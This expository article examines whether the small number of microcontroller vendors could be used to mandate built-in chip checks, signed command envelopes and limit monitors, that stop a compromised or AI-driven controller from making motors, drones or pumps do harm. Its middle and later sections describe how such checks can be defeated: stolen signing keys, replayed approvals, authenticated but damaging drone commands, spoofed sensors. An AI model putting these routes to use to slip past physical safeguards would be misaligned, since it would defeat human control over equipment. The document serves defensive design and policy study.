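# Microcontroller vendor concentration as a lever for built-in safety checks

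## Microcontrollers, power chips and the idea of a built-in safety check

A microcontroller (MCU) is a small, cheap computer on a single chip, which holds the processor, the memory and the circuits that link them to the outside world. It usually runs one program for the whole life of the product it is built into. Washing machines, insulin pumps, drones and factory robots depend on microcontrollers, and a modern car contains dozens. The microcontroller's software produces physical effects through a power chip, which switches or regulates the current to a motor, heater or other load, or drives the switch that does so.

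Some AI safety researchers would like to put a safeguard at that point. Under their proposals, dangerous equipment would act only after a chip had checked that the action was allowed, so an attacker, human or AI, who had taken over every computer upstream still could not make the machine do harm. Someone would have to get this check into the chips. Governments have some control over the most advanced AI chips because very few factories can make them. They have no such control over the chips in motors and valves, because a great many plants make those. The next possible point of control is the firms that design and sell these chips.

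### From command to motion

An industrial motor drive shows what each chip does. The drive is a box between the mains supply and an electric motor that controls the motor's speed. Pumps, fans, conveyor belts and centrifuges use drives like this, and the joints of industrial robots use similar ones.

When a plant's control computer sends a motor drive a command to run at 1,500 revolutions per minute, the drive's microcontroller stores that number as its target. Then, roughly ten thousand times a second, it measures the current in the motor's windings, measures or estimates the speed of the shaft, compares that speed with the target, and computes the next voltage for each of the motor's three windings.

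The microcontroller cannot supply that voltage itself. One of its pins puts out about 3 volts and a few thousandths of an amp, while a mid-sized motor needs several hundred volts and tens of amps. The microcontroller provides only the timing, as six streams of on-off pulses, one for each of six power transistors. A power chip called a gate driver boosts each pulse enough to turn its transistor fully on or off. The transistors, which are also power chips, work in pairs, one pair per winding. Each pair connects its winding to either the positive or the negative side of a high-voltage supply that the drive makes from the mains. If that supply is 600 volts and the winding spends 60% of the time on the positive side, it gets 360 volts on average. The drive varies that percentage smoothly, and the windings even out the pulses into three waves, each a third of a cycle behind the last. Together,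 the waves produce a rotating magnetic field that turns the shaft.

Those six pulse streams determine everything the motor does, so whoever controls the microcontroller's program controls the motor, except for any limits the power chips enforce themselves. Many gate drivers shut off when the current gets too high, and no upstream command can override them. This is a primitive built-in check, but it protects the drive and doesn't test whether the motor should be turning. The checks that safety researchers have in mind would block the pulses unless the command came with a valid authorisation or proof.

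### The 2023 proposal

The strong form of the idea comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they assume that advanced AI systems will hack at least as well as the best people do, and that training one company's model to behave well gives no protection against another's. They want a barrier that holds however clever the attacker is, and they think only mathematical proof can provide it.

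Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the late 1990s. An untrusted author writes a program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the user's safety policy, and the user's machine checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is mechanical. The checker they cite for the Metamath proof language takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrustworthy AI can therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people understand the safety policy and trust the checker, and the AI does not write the checker.

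Tegmark and Omohundro then extend the scheme from programs to physical actions. Their *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action. It can check a full mathematical proof, a cryptographic signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce), or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Their examples range from a lock that opens only for the right key to a plane that cannot fly into buildings. A *provable meta-contract* governs how anyone may change the other contracts, for instance by a specified vote.

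They apply this to a bioterrorism scenario in which a group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesise the DNA and spreads the result by drone. With provable contracts, the design software would not release an unproven design, the synthesis machine would not run, and the drone would not take off. Their list of things to protect starts with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by the processors that run AI and the factories and supply chains behind those processors. They suggest sensors that detect physical tampering and erase a device's cryptographic keys, but admit that vandals could easily disable a device that shuts itself down when disturbed.

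The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence), and the argument for "only" comes from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem holds that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. Real computers have finitely many states. So, they reason, if a safety property of a computer has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a strong enough adversary may find that sequence. This is right as far as it goes, but the proof that must exist could amount to a list of every state the machine can be in, and a microcontroller with 64 kilobytes of working memory has $2^{524{,}288}$ of those. Failure to find a proof tells an engineer very little. For programs in general the position is worse. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) writes the safety of a program $P$ as

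$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\,\forall s\,\neg\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

that is, for every input $x$ and at every point $s$ of the run, $P$ does not violate the rule. No single procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones, and some safe programs have no proof in a given theory. Even an accepted proof assures the deployed system only under four conditions, of which the first is that the checker itself accepts nothing but real proofs. Engineers can live with most of this by keeping programs simple enough to prove. A motor drive is a decent candidate, since "never exceed this speed" is an easy rule to write down.

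The 2023 paper only briefly discusses how the hardware would spread. It calls for global industry standards and a legal mandate on makers of sufficiently powerful hardware, which mostly means AI processors. Its challenge problems include motors as one of the kinds of hardware that still need a formal theory.

### What has happened to the idea since

The next year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which broadened the proposal into a family of approaches that combine a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe there, and a verifier that checks plans against both. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) also builds on the proposal, but drops the requirement for proofs about the AI's own code. The user sets a policy, the AI agent submits an action with a short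 certificate, and the verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation. This design would suit a small device because the heavy computation happens elsewhere.

Proving that code meets its specification has become easier. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI*, a November talk, that the success rate for automatically verifying existing human-written code rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those numbers are about a year old, and models have improved a good deal since. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which assembled the test tasks, supplies the formal specification for each one, so the results don't measure whether an AI can write the specification.

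Most of the criticism falls on that missing step, and on the gap between a proof and a physical object. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from August 2024, discusses the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs. Nobody proved that the rover would land, and by one analysis that the essay cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on a Mars mission. The essay also argues that proving a DNA synthesiser harmless would require simulating whole human bodies over years. Another problem it raises is how the owner can know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, with the same transistors and no back door. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* describes a program with a valid proof that it will halt within a day, which keeps running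 because it has exploited an operating-system bug that the proof did not model. Criticism also comes from people who expect disaster from advanced AI. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No", on the grounds that a proof about the real world fails whenever its author is wrong about the world.

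One commenter under the *Limitations* essay found it uncharitable, and has a point about the DNA example. The proposal was for synthesisers that cannot make certain listed pathogens, which they could do by comparing sequences against a list, without simulating bodies. A motor drive is an even easier case, because a chip can check a signature or hold a speed limit without a theory of harm. The objection about the machine on the bench still fully applies, though, and Omohundro himself gives reasons to take it seriously. His *Regulating AGI* restates the rule strictly (the contract executes an action if and only if its proof verifies) but concedes that devices in an adversary's possession are much harder to secure than those in a guarded data centre, and that hardware costs far more to change than software. Both problems matter for motor drives, which sit in other people's factories, often for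 decades.

There is a bet on whether anyone can deliver a proof about even a simple physical object. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in their project list *Provably Safe AI*, proposed designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims, called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against Ben Goldhaber's $1,000. Goldhaber wins if a verified design exists in at least three physical copies by the end of 2026 and then survives credible expert attempts to pick it through 2027. He has since put his own chances below 10% because no relevant project had started, so his estimate is only weak evidence that such a lock is impossible.

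### What makes a chokepoint

A check of any kind helps only if it is built into the equipment, and manufacturers have little reason to add one unasked. This explains the interest in chokepoints, which are stages of supply so concentrated that whoever controls them can deny the product to others. A chokepoint must have few suppliers, since a government cannot police hundreds. Buyers must also have no ready substitute, or denial would have little effect. Finally, the suppliers must be within reach of governments that are willing to cooperate, because an unfriendly country would control any monopoly located there.

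Advanced AI chips come close to meeting all of these conditions, most clearly in the tools used to make them. Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that use it. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The factories, or fabs, are nearly as concentrated. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) lists three firms competing at the newest 2-nanometre generation: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. In *Foundry 2.0*, an IDC forecast, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to take 44% of this year's foundry market (a foundry is a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs), and its share of the most advanced work is higher. The substitute condition holds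 least firmly, because Chinese fabs have produced 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, though with lower yields.

Microcontrollers and power chips don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Their makers use mature nodes, which are processes of 28 nanometres or larger, because big transistors withstand higher voltages, the permanent memory that holds a microcontroller's program is hard to shrink, and a motor gains nothing from a faster processor. The machines for these processes are older, several firms have sold them, and they can be bought second-hand. Much of the production still runs on 8-inch wafers, which the leading fabs long ago replaced with 12-inch ones for advanced chips.

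Mature-node capacity is spreading, particularly to China. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) attributes nearly 70% of the current expansion in 12-inch mature-node capacity to Chinese foundries, while TSMC and Samsung have been cutting their 8-inch lines since the second half of 2025. An older projection in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* put China's share of the world's total mature-process capacity at 39% by 2027. The Office of the United States Trade Representative, which opened a trade investigation in late 2024, uses a somewhat different category, logic chips made on older processes. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024) reports its figures, which show that China nearly doubled its share in six years and project that it will reach about half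 the world's capacity by 2029. The 2027 and 2029 figures are forecasts, and the American figures come from a government with a case to make, but all the sources indicate that China's share is growing.

Mature-node manufacturing is therefore a weak lever, because it has too many suppliers and because China, which is adding most of the capacity, is the country least likely to help Washington enforce anything. TrendForce notes that customers need time to qualify a new foundry and that a new design typically takes nearly a year to reach mass production, so a sudden cut-off would still hurt for about a year. Plants are also busy, with 8-inch lines at the top ten foundries running near 90% of capacity, and this has pushed orders towards Chinese fabs, which offer steadier prices and more spare capacity.

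A fab, however, only prints the pattern a customer sends it. The vendor, meaning the firm that designs a chip and sells it under its own name, chooses the circuitry and writes the code that runs when the power comes on, and a handful of vendors account for most microcontroller sales. Any of them could add a built-in check whichever fab it used, but it could not stop a rival from having a design without the check made at another fab. This limit matters little when an attacker takes over a drive already installed in a factory and has to use the chip inside it (the takeover case), but it matters a great deal when someone builds new equipment and can choose the parts (the build case). Can control over who designs and sells the chips replace control over who makes them?

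## How few vendors sell the world's microcontrollers

Five companies took an estimated 78.6% of the $22.2 billion spent on microcontrollers in 2025, according to the market research firm Omdia. *Unternehmenspräsentation* (2026), the German chipmaker Infineon's company presentation from August, lists their shares: Infineon 23.1%, NXP 19.4%, Renesas 15.6%, STMicroelectronics 13.0% and Microchip 7.5%. heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*, which also uses Omdia's estimates, gives a market of $22.1 billion and a combined share of "around 80 percent".

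Texas Instruments is missing from this list, although it was the ninth-largest chip company of any kind in 2022. It was not far off that year, in sixth place with 6.9%, according to Omdia's top ten as reproduced in Infineon's *Third Quarter FY 2023 Quarterly Update* (2023). Shares drop steeply after that, to 1.6% for China's GigaDevice in seventh place and 1.2% for the tenth vendor. The top ten together held 89%, so the other 11% belonged to at least ten more vendors, since none of them can have had more than 1.2%. A government that wanted a check in most new microcontrollers would therefore have six firms to deal with, and each additional firm would add very little.

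Cars are the largest microcontroller segment with good separate figures. Infineon's *Second Quarter FY 2026 Quarterly Update* (2026) reproduces TechInsights' estimates for last year. All shares in this table are of revenue.

| Vendor | Home | All microcontrollers, 2022 (Omdia) | All microcontrollers, 2025 (Omdia) | Car microcontrollers, 2025 (TechInsights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Germany | 12.6% | 23.1% | 36.0% |
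| NXP | Netherlands | 16.6% | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| Renesas | Japan | 16.6% | 15.6% | 22.0% |
| STMicroelectronics | Netherlands and Switzerland | 17.3% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| Microchip | United States | 13.4% | 7.5% | 7.0% or less |
| Texas Instruments | United States | 6.9% | 7.5% or less | 7.5% |

### Nine owners became four

Mergers caused much of this concentration. Renesas combines the chip divisions of three Japanese groups, Hitachi, NEC and Mitsubishi. NXP bought Freescale, a former division of Motorola, in 2015. Microchip bought its competitor Atmel the next year, and Infineon bought the American firm Cypress in 2020. These deals alone reduced nine owners of microcontroller designs to four.

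Infineon has kept making acquisitions, lately of chips used alongside microcontrollers. In August 2025 it completed its purchase of Marvell's automotive Ethernet business for about €2.2 billion. That business makes the network chips that link the computers in a car. Infineon has also agreed to buy a range of sensors from ams OSRAM for €570 million. Neither deal directly adds much to its microcontroller share, but a carmaker that already buys network chips and sensors from Infineon has one more reason to buy its microcontrollers there too.

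Infineon (2025) reports that its microcontroller business has grown by an average of 13.0% a year since 2015, against 4.0% for the market. The company credits its products and development tools, but it also bought Cypress in the middle of that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the acquisition.

The mergers reduced the number of owners much more than the number of designs. Almost every phone runs on the same family of processor cores, but microcontrollers still use many, and heise online lists eight besides the common Arm designs. Microchip sells chips with its own PIC core alongside chips with the AVR core that came from Atmel. Infineon has separate families called AURIX, TRAVEO, PSOC and XMC, which use two core architectures, and it has announced a family for cars based on a third, the open RISC-V standard. Each of the large vendors also makes many variants of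 its chips. Even if a government persuaded five vendors to build in a safety check, the work could take several times that many engineering projects, because a check designed for one family would need adapting for the next.

### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

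The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ for a monopoly and 10 for a market with a thousand equal firms. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, and a merger between firms with shares $a$ and $b$ raises the index by $2ab$. Competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine more closely.

For the five leading microcontroller vendors,

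$$23.1^2 + 19.4^2 + 15.6^2 + 13.0^2 + 7.5^2 \approx 1{,}379.$$

The vendors that make up the remaining 21.4% of the market also add to the index, but none can be bigger than Microchip because they rank below it. They would add the most, about 153 points, if they were two firms at 7.5% and one at 6.4%, so the true index is between 1,379 and 1,532. If Texas Instruments has kept its 2022 share and the other vendors in this group are still as small as they were then, the index is about 1,440. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is about seven. The same calculation for 2022 gives an index of about 1,250, or eight equal-sized firms.

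Key markets in the advanced chip supply chain are far more concentrated. ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so that market scores the maximum 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. IDC forecasts that TSMC will take 44% of this year's foundry market, which alone would add 1,936 points to that market's score, more than the microcontroller market's total.

The index also gives small vendors little weight, because it was built to detect firms that can raise prices. In 2022 the four smallest vendors in the top ten had 5.6% of the market between them and added only eight points to the index. This low weighting is a weakness in the build case, where one willing seller with 1% of the market has more than enough unchecked chips for anyone assembling a new machine. In the takeover case, the share held by the big vendors is the better guide.

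### Dollars, chips and cars

Omdia's shares measure revenue, but the reach of a built-in safety check depends on how many machines contain the chips. The two measures can differ widely because a car's engine controller costs many times as much as the chip in an electric toothbrush. If the five leaders charged twice as much per chip on average as everyone else, their 78.6% of revenue would be 65% of the chips. At four times the price, it would be 48%. These ratios are only illustrations, but the leaders' share of chips is probably smaller than their share of revenue, since they sell so much to carmakers, who pay extra for parts that survive heat and vibration and meet safety standards.

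Revenue also varies more than the number of machines in use. The market fell by a fifth, from $28.0 billion in 2023 to $22.4 billion in 2024. Market shares and total market size imply that Microchip's microcontroller sales fell from about $3.6 billion in 2022 to $1.7 billion in 2025, while Infineon's rose from $3.4 billion to $5.1 billion. The chips Microchip sold in its better years are still running in people's equipment, so the 2022 market shares, which were more evenly spread, may be a better guide to whose chips are in existing machines than the current shares.

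Some of Infineon's rise may also come from how Omdia sorts chips into categories. Omdia put Infineon's share at 12.6% for 2022 in an edition from May 2023, and at 17.8% for 2023 in an edition from March 2025. Five points is a large gain for one year in a business where customers keep a chip for the life of a product. Infineon's revenue also suggests that Omdia uses a broad definition. Infineon puts about 35% of its €14.7 billion revenue for the year to September 2025 under "control & connectivity", or roughly €5.1 billion ($5.4 to $6.0 billion at the exchange rates of the time). That category includes wireless chips as well as microcontrollers, yet Omdia's figures imply $5.1 billion for microcontrollers alone, which leaves little room for anything else. Infineon's own list of microcontroller products includes security microcontrollers, which are used in bank cards and passports. If Omdia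 counts those too, some of Infineon's 23% share comes from chips in products that have no motor to protect.

The market also looks different with and without cars. Five vendors hold 92% of automotive microcontroller revenue, and the concentration index is about 2,300, equivalent to just over four equal firms. EEJournal's *Infineon bolsters global lead in automotive semiconductors* put Infineon's share of that revenue at 32.0% in 2024, up 3.6 points in a shrinking market, and its share reached 36.0% a year later.

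Combining the two sets of shares gives a rough estimate of the market outside cars, but it requires assuming what fraction of all microcontroller revenue comes from cars. That fraction can't be much above 64%, or Infineon's car sales alone would exceed its total sales. If it is half, Infineon has only about 10% of the market outside cars and Renesas about 9%, while NXP and STMicroelectronics have about 19% each. The five overall leaders together would then hold between 66% and 73% outside cars, depending on how much Microchip sells to carmakers, compared with at least 84.5% in cars. If cars make up only a third of revenue, the five hold 72% to 76% of the rest. These estimates combine data from two research firms that may define microcontrollers differently, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The finding that the five hold a smaller share outside cars is more reliable, because it follows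 from Infineon and Renesas being so much stronger in cars than overall.

The motor drives, pumps and laboratory machines that worry safety researchers belong to the non-automotive part of the microcontroller market. The headline figure overstates how concentrated that part is, and Infineon, the overall leader, is probably not its most important vendor.

The research firms' revisions are a smaller problem. Omdia first put Infineon's 2025 share at 23.2% and later at 23.1%, and it revised the 2024 share from 21.3% to 21.4%, the number in Silicon Saxony's *Infineon extends its leading position in the global microcontroller market* (2026). TechInsights added more small and emerging vendors to its car ranking for 2025 and restated 2024 to match, according to Electronica Azi's *Infineon further extends its global leadership in the automotive semiconductor market*. A ranking can easily miss such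 vendors, and a buyer who wanted to avoid a check would look for them. But they added little revenue. Infineon's 2024 share of car microcontrollers was 32.0% before the change and, going by the reported gain of 3.9 points, about 32.1% after it.

Infineon published nearly all these numbers. It has an interest in promoting a ranking it leads, but the estimates come from outside firms, and it also published Omdia's table in 2023, when it ranked fifth. A more serious gap is the lack of a comparable table based on the number of chips sold instead of dollars.

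### Which governments can bind them

A vendor has to obey the laws of the country where it is legally based and the rules of any market where it wants to sell. The six leading vendors are all based in the United States or in countries that Washington considers friendly. Infineon is German and NXP is Dutch. STMicroelectronics is a Dutch company with its headquarters in Geneva, and the French and Italian states are among its largest shareholders. These three took 55.5% of world microcontroller revenue in 2025. Renesas is Japanese, and Microchip and Texas Instruments are American. In 2022, the last year for which Omdia's share for Texas Instruments is available, the six had 83.4% of the market.

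The American, Japanese and Dutch governments have already cooperated on chipmaking equipment, which is some evidence that they could cooperate again. But the European Union would have to play a much larger part in this case, because no US president can order Infineon to redesign its chips. The US government does have some indirect influence over the company, which sells in the US market and has engineering sites in San José, Austin and more than a dozen other American locations.

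The EU has already shown that its market rules can change what goes into a chip. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products sold in the Union, whoever makes them, and Infineon says it is developing microcontroller architectures that already meet those requirements. But the Act protects a device's owner against intruders, which customers want. A built-in check of the sort Tegmark and Omohundro propose could also refuse the owner's commands, so vendors would have much less commercial reason to prepare for it early.

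China has influence over Infineon, although it has no legal authority over the company's head office in Munich. Mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for 29% of Infineon's sales in its 2025 fiscal year, the largest share of any region in its accounts, compared with 12% for the Americas. Infineon is also the largest supplier of automotive chips in China. The carmaker Geely uses Infineon's AURIX microcontrollers in powertrains, battery management and driver assistance. One of Infineon's 14 manufacturing sites is in Wuxi. If a European government ordered Infineon to build a check into every chip and Beijing objected, more than a quarter of the company's sales would be at risk.

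### Rented factories

Most of the big vendors own fabs but also use foundries. According to heise online, the large European vendors have TSMC, GlobalFoundries or UMC make some of their microcontrollers. Infineon and NXP are partners in the ESMC fab that TSMC is building in Dresden, and STMicroelectronics works with the Chinese foundry Hua Hong on chips it sells in China. In 2023 Infineon planned to outsource about 40% of its manufacturing across all products over time.

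Using outside foundries makes a built-in check harder to engineer. The memory that holds the check's cryptographic keys depends on the manufacturing process, so a vendor that uses two foundries may have to design and test that memory twice. The foundry also receives the full layout of the chip, so the check has to stay secure even when others know how it works. A buyer who fears a dishonest foundry also needs a way to confirm that the finished chip matches the design. Critics of provable safety raise the same problem about whole machines.

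Newcomers can also pay foundries to make their chips, so the established vendors' hold on the market depends on their designs, their software tools and the cost to customers of switching.

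## What a check inside a microcontroller would do

If one of these vendors put a check into its next microcontroller, the chip in a motor drive would send no pulses to the gate drivers until it had confirmed that the command was allowed. Engineers would have little to invent, because many microcontrollers already run a similar test when a software update arrives.

### From the key to the output pin

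The check depends on a public key that the vendor or the equipment maker writes into the chip at the factory. The matching private key signs messages, and the public key can only test those signatures. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how the SUIT standard does this for updates to small devices. The software's maintainer creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and installs the public key on each device along with its first program. In the usual elliptic-curve schemes, the public key takes up 32 bytes and a signature 64. Since the chip doesn't hold the private key, an attacker who copies its entire memory still can't forge an approval. But an attacker who replaces the public key with their own can approve anything, so the chip has to protect that part of its memory from changes.

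A key that can never change is risky because drives stay in service for decades. In that time, someone may steal the private key or build a quantum computer large enough to break elliptic-curve signatures. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls for a secure way to update the embedded key. But whoever can update the key controls the check, so a new key would need stricter approval than an ordinary command, perhaps signatures from several parties. Tegmark and Omohundro intended their meta-contracts for decisions like this.

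When the power comes on, the processor first runs a short program from memory that nobody can rewrite. This program computes a hash of the main program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program does, and verifies the maker's signature on that hash. If the signature is invalid, the main program never runs. The built-in check needs this process, called secure boot, because an attacker who can replace the drive's program could otherwise leave the check out.

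SUIT protects updates against two attacks that would work equally well against commands. An attacker can resend an old update that has a valid signature and a known flaw, so each update carries a sequence number, and the device rejects any update whose number hasn't gone up. An attacker can also send a genuine update meant for a different device, so the signed data includes conditions that the device has to meet. An authorisation for a motor drive would likewise contain the command, the drive's identity and a sequence number, all under one signature. Otherwise someone could record Monday's approval and replay it on Friday, or use a fan's approval on a centrifuge.

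The chip verifies the signature, compares the identity and the number with its own records, and applies any further rules. If everything passes, it opens a gate in the circuitry between the pulse generator and the pins. Only the checking code may control that gate. If the drive's ordinary program could also open it, an attacker who took over that program could bypass the check. The chip therefore has to run code at two privilege levels, separated by hardware.

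Someone also has to decide what happens when the check fails. Without pulses, a motor coasts to a stop, which is harmless for a conveyor belt but possibly disastrous for a pump that cools a chemical reactor. It might be better to keep that pump running at the last approved speed.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature guarantees that someone with the private key approved exactly this message, but not that the person chose well or knew what the machine was connected to. In the takeover case, the protection depends almost entirely on where the private key is kept. If the plant's control computer holds it, an attacker who takes over that computer can sign any command, and the check achieves nothing. The signing has to happen on a machine the attacker can't reach, with a person or a strict program reviewing each request, and that machine becomes the obvious next target.

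On drones, a command that would pass a signature check can still do harm. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has taken over the ground station and can send well-formed, authenticated commands. MAVLink, a protocol that many drones use, defines over 300 commands, one of which opens the parachute. The documentation for the ArduPilot autopilot lists conditions for using it, including that the drone isn't climbing, but earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce them, and they opened the parachute during an ascent. In PX4, another autopilot, researchers set two of the steering parameters high, and the drone then crashed at a pitch rate of 221 degrees a second. The default limit is 220, but an operator can raise it by command to as much as 1,800.

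### Why the chip must approve a range in advance

Signatures also take a long time to test by the standards of a motor. The drive computes new voltages roughly ten thousand times a second, so one control period lasts about 100 microseconds. If a signature test takes $C$ processor cycles, the processor runs at $f$ cycles a second and a control period lasts $T$ seconds, the test uses up

$$N = \frac{C}{fT}$$

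control periods. Docs.rs' *p256-cm4 0.4.0*, the documentation for a fast software library, gives $C$ as about 1.23 million for the widely used P-256 signature on an STMicroelectronics chip. At 100 MHz that comes to 12 milliseconds, or 123 periods. To finish within one period, the processor would have to run at 12 GHz, which is far beyond any microcontroller.

Other schemes and other software give very different times. *Peregrino* (2026) and *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) cover post-quantum signatures, which should withstand quantum computers, while Microchip's *Software ECDSA Verification* describes an unoptimised version of P-256. Many vendors use Arm's Cortex-M4 processor core and its simpler, cheaper Cortex-M0+.

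| Signature | Processor | Time for one test | Control periods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1024 (post-quantum) | Cortex-M4, 168 MHz | 6.1 ms | 61 | *Peregrino* |
| P-256, optimised | Cortex-M4, at 100 MHz | 12 ms | 123 | Docs.rs |
| Falcon-512 (post-quantum) | Cortex-M4, 64 MHz | 15 ms | 150 | Banegas and colleagues |
| Ed25519, fast library | Cortex-M4, 64 MHz | 40 ms | 400 | Banegas and colleagues |
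| ML-DSA-44 (post-quantum) | Cortex-M0+, 125 MHz | 44 ms | 440 | *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* |
| Ed25519, compact library | Cortex-M4, 64 MHz | 1,953 ms | 19,530 | Banegas and colleagues |
| P-256, generic code | 100 million instructions a second | 4,180 ms | 41,800 | Microchip |

Most of the spread in speed comes from the software. The two Ed25519 rows show the same signature scheme on the same chip, but the fast library is almost fifty times quicker because it stores precomputed tables, which take up nearly 9 KB of extra program memory. The post-quantum schemes are surprisingly fast, but their signatures are larger, at 666 bytes for Falcon-512 against 64 for Ed25519. On the cheap M0+ core, the time for an ML-DSA test varied by only about 0.1% from run to run, so an engineer can predict how long it will take.

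Special circuitry isn't always faster than software. The STMicroelectronics chip's built-in accelerator for this kind of arithmetic took 10.5 million cycles, more than eight times as many as the optimised software, though it leaves the processor free for other work in the meantime.

Authentication takes less computation if both sides share one secret key. At Microchip's figure of 195 cycles to hash a byte, authenticating a short command this way would take about 50,000 cycles, or five control periods at 100 MHz. But every drive would then hold a key that can create approvals as well as check them, so a thief who extracted it from one drive could command every other drive that shared it.

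A practical approach is to sign an operating envelope, meaning a range of permitted behaviour, before the machine needs it. An envelope might allow a motor drive to run at up to 1,500 revolutions per minute for the next 24 hours and accelerate by up to 500 revolutions per minute each second. The chip can check the signature in the background while the motor runs under the previous envelope. With 5% of the processor's time, this takes about a quarter of a second for a P-256 signature. After that, each control period needs only a few additions and comparisons, which use a handful of the 10,000 cycles available.

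The approver then signs for a range without seeing what the machine does inside it. An attacker could wear out the gearbox by repeatedly swinging the motor between zero and full speed, unless the envelope also limits how often the speed may change. A short envelope gives an attacker less time to exploit an outdated approval, but the plant stops whenever the network fails for longer than the envelope lasts.

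### Limits in every control period

A limit check doesn't need to know who sent the command, because it tests the action itself. Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues, in *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems*, prove that one such check works. Theirs is a monitor, a small program that sits between the control software and the motors of a drone and adjusts any output that would break a rule. In the simplest version the rule is a top speed $V$. The control software proposes an acceleration $a_p$, the current speed is $v$, and the monitor will run again within time $\Delta$. The monitor sets the actual acceleration to

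$$a' = \begin{cases} a_p & \text{if } v + a_p\Delta \le V,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proof shows that if the speed is within the limit when the monitor runs, it is still within the limit when the monitor next runs. If the monitor accepts a positive $a_p$, the speed peaks at the end of the interval, at no more than $v + a_p\Delta$, which the monitor has already checked against $V$. If $a_p$ is zero or negative, the speed can't rise. If the monitor refuses $a_p$, the speed stays the same. A machine that starts within the limit therefore never exceeds it. The proof holds for any $a_p$, even if an attacker has rewritten the control software.

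The speed at which the monitor must step in depends heavily on $\Delta$, the time between its runs. Take a motor with a limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute and a proposed acceleration of 5,000 revolutions per minute each second. If the monitor runs every 100 microseconds, the motor can gain half a revolution per minute between runs, so the monitor needs to step in only at 1,499.5. If the monitor had to wait 12 milliseconds for a signature test each time, the motor could gain 60 revolutions per minute, and the monitor would have to step in at 1,440.

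Malecha and colleagues combined monitors of this kind to keep a simulated quadcopter inside a box, which took much harder mathematics because a drone moves sideways by tilting. They leave sensor error as an open problem. If the maximum error in a speed reading is known, the monitor can add it to $v$ and give up a little usable speed. There is no such maximum when an attacker controls the sensor. For example, a sensor that reports half the true speed would let the motor reach 3,000 revolutions per minute under a limit of 1,500.

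Motor drives can avoid this problem in a way that drones can't. In an ordinary induction motor, the shaft turns slightly slower than the rotating field that the drive's pulses create. In a common four-pole motor, a field at 50 cycles a second turns 1,500 times a minute. A check that caps the pulse pattern at 50 cycles a second therefore caps the shaft speed regardless of the sensor readings, unless the load pulls the shaft faster, as a descending crane hook can. However, the chip can't detect which motor is connected, and a two-pole motor turns twice as fast at the same frequency, so the settings that describe the motor would need signatures too.

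Dose limits are harder to write. In 2011, the security researcher Jerome Radcliff showed that he could hack his own insulin pump by radio and make it deliver wrong doses (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). A cap on the insulin delivered per hour would have limited the harm, if the chip kept a running total that survived a power cut. The right cap varies by patient, so a doctor has to set it, and changing it requires separate authorisation.

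A limit check can catch only harms that appear in something the chip can measure. A machine's builder usually knows the motor's highest safe speed and can write a rule for it. But a laboratory centrifuge spins at the same speed whether it holds blood samples or a dangerous virus.

### Checking a proof

The strongest form of the check uses proof-carrying code, the scheme that Tegmark and Omohundro build on. The chip would check a program's proof once, when it loads the program, so speed matters less than it does when checking commands. A proof covers every input the program could receive, including untested ones.

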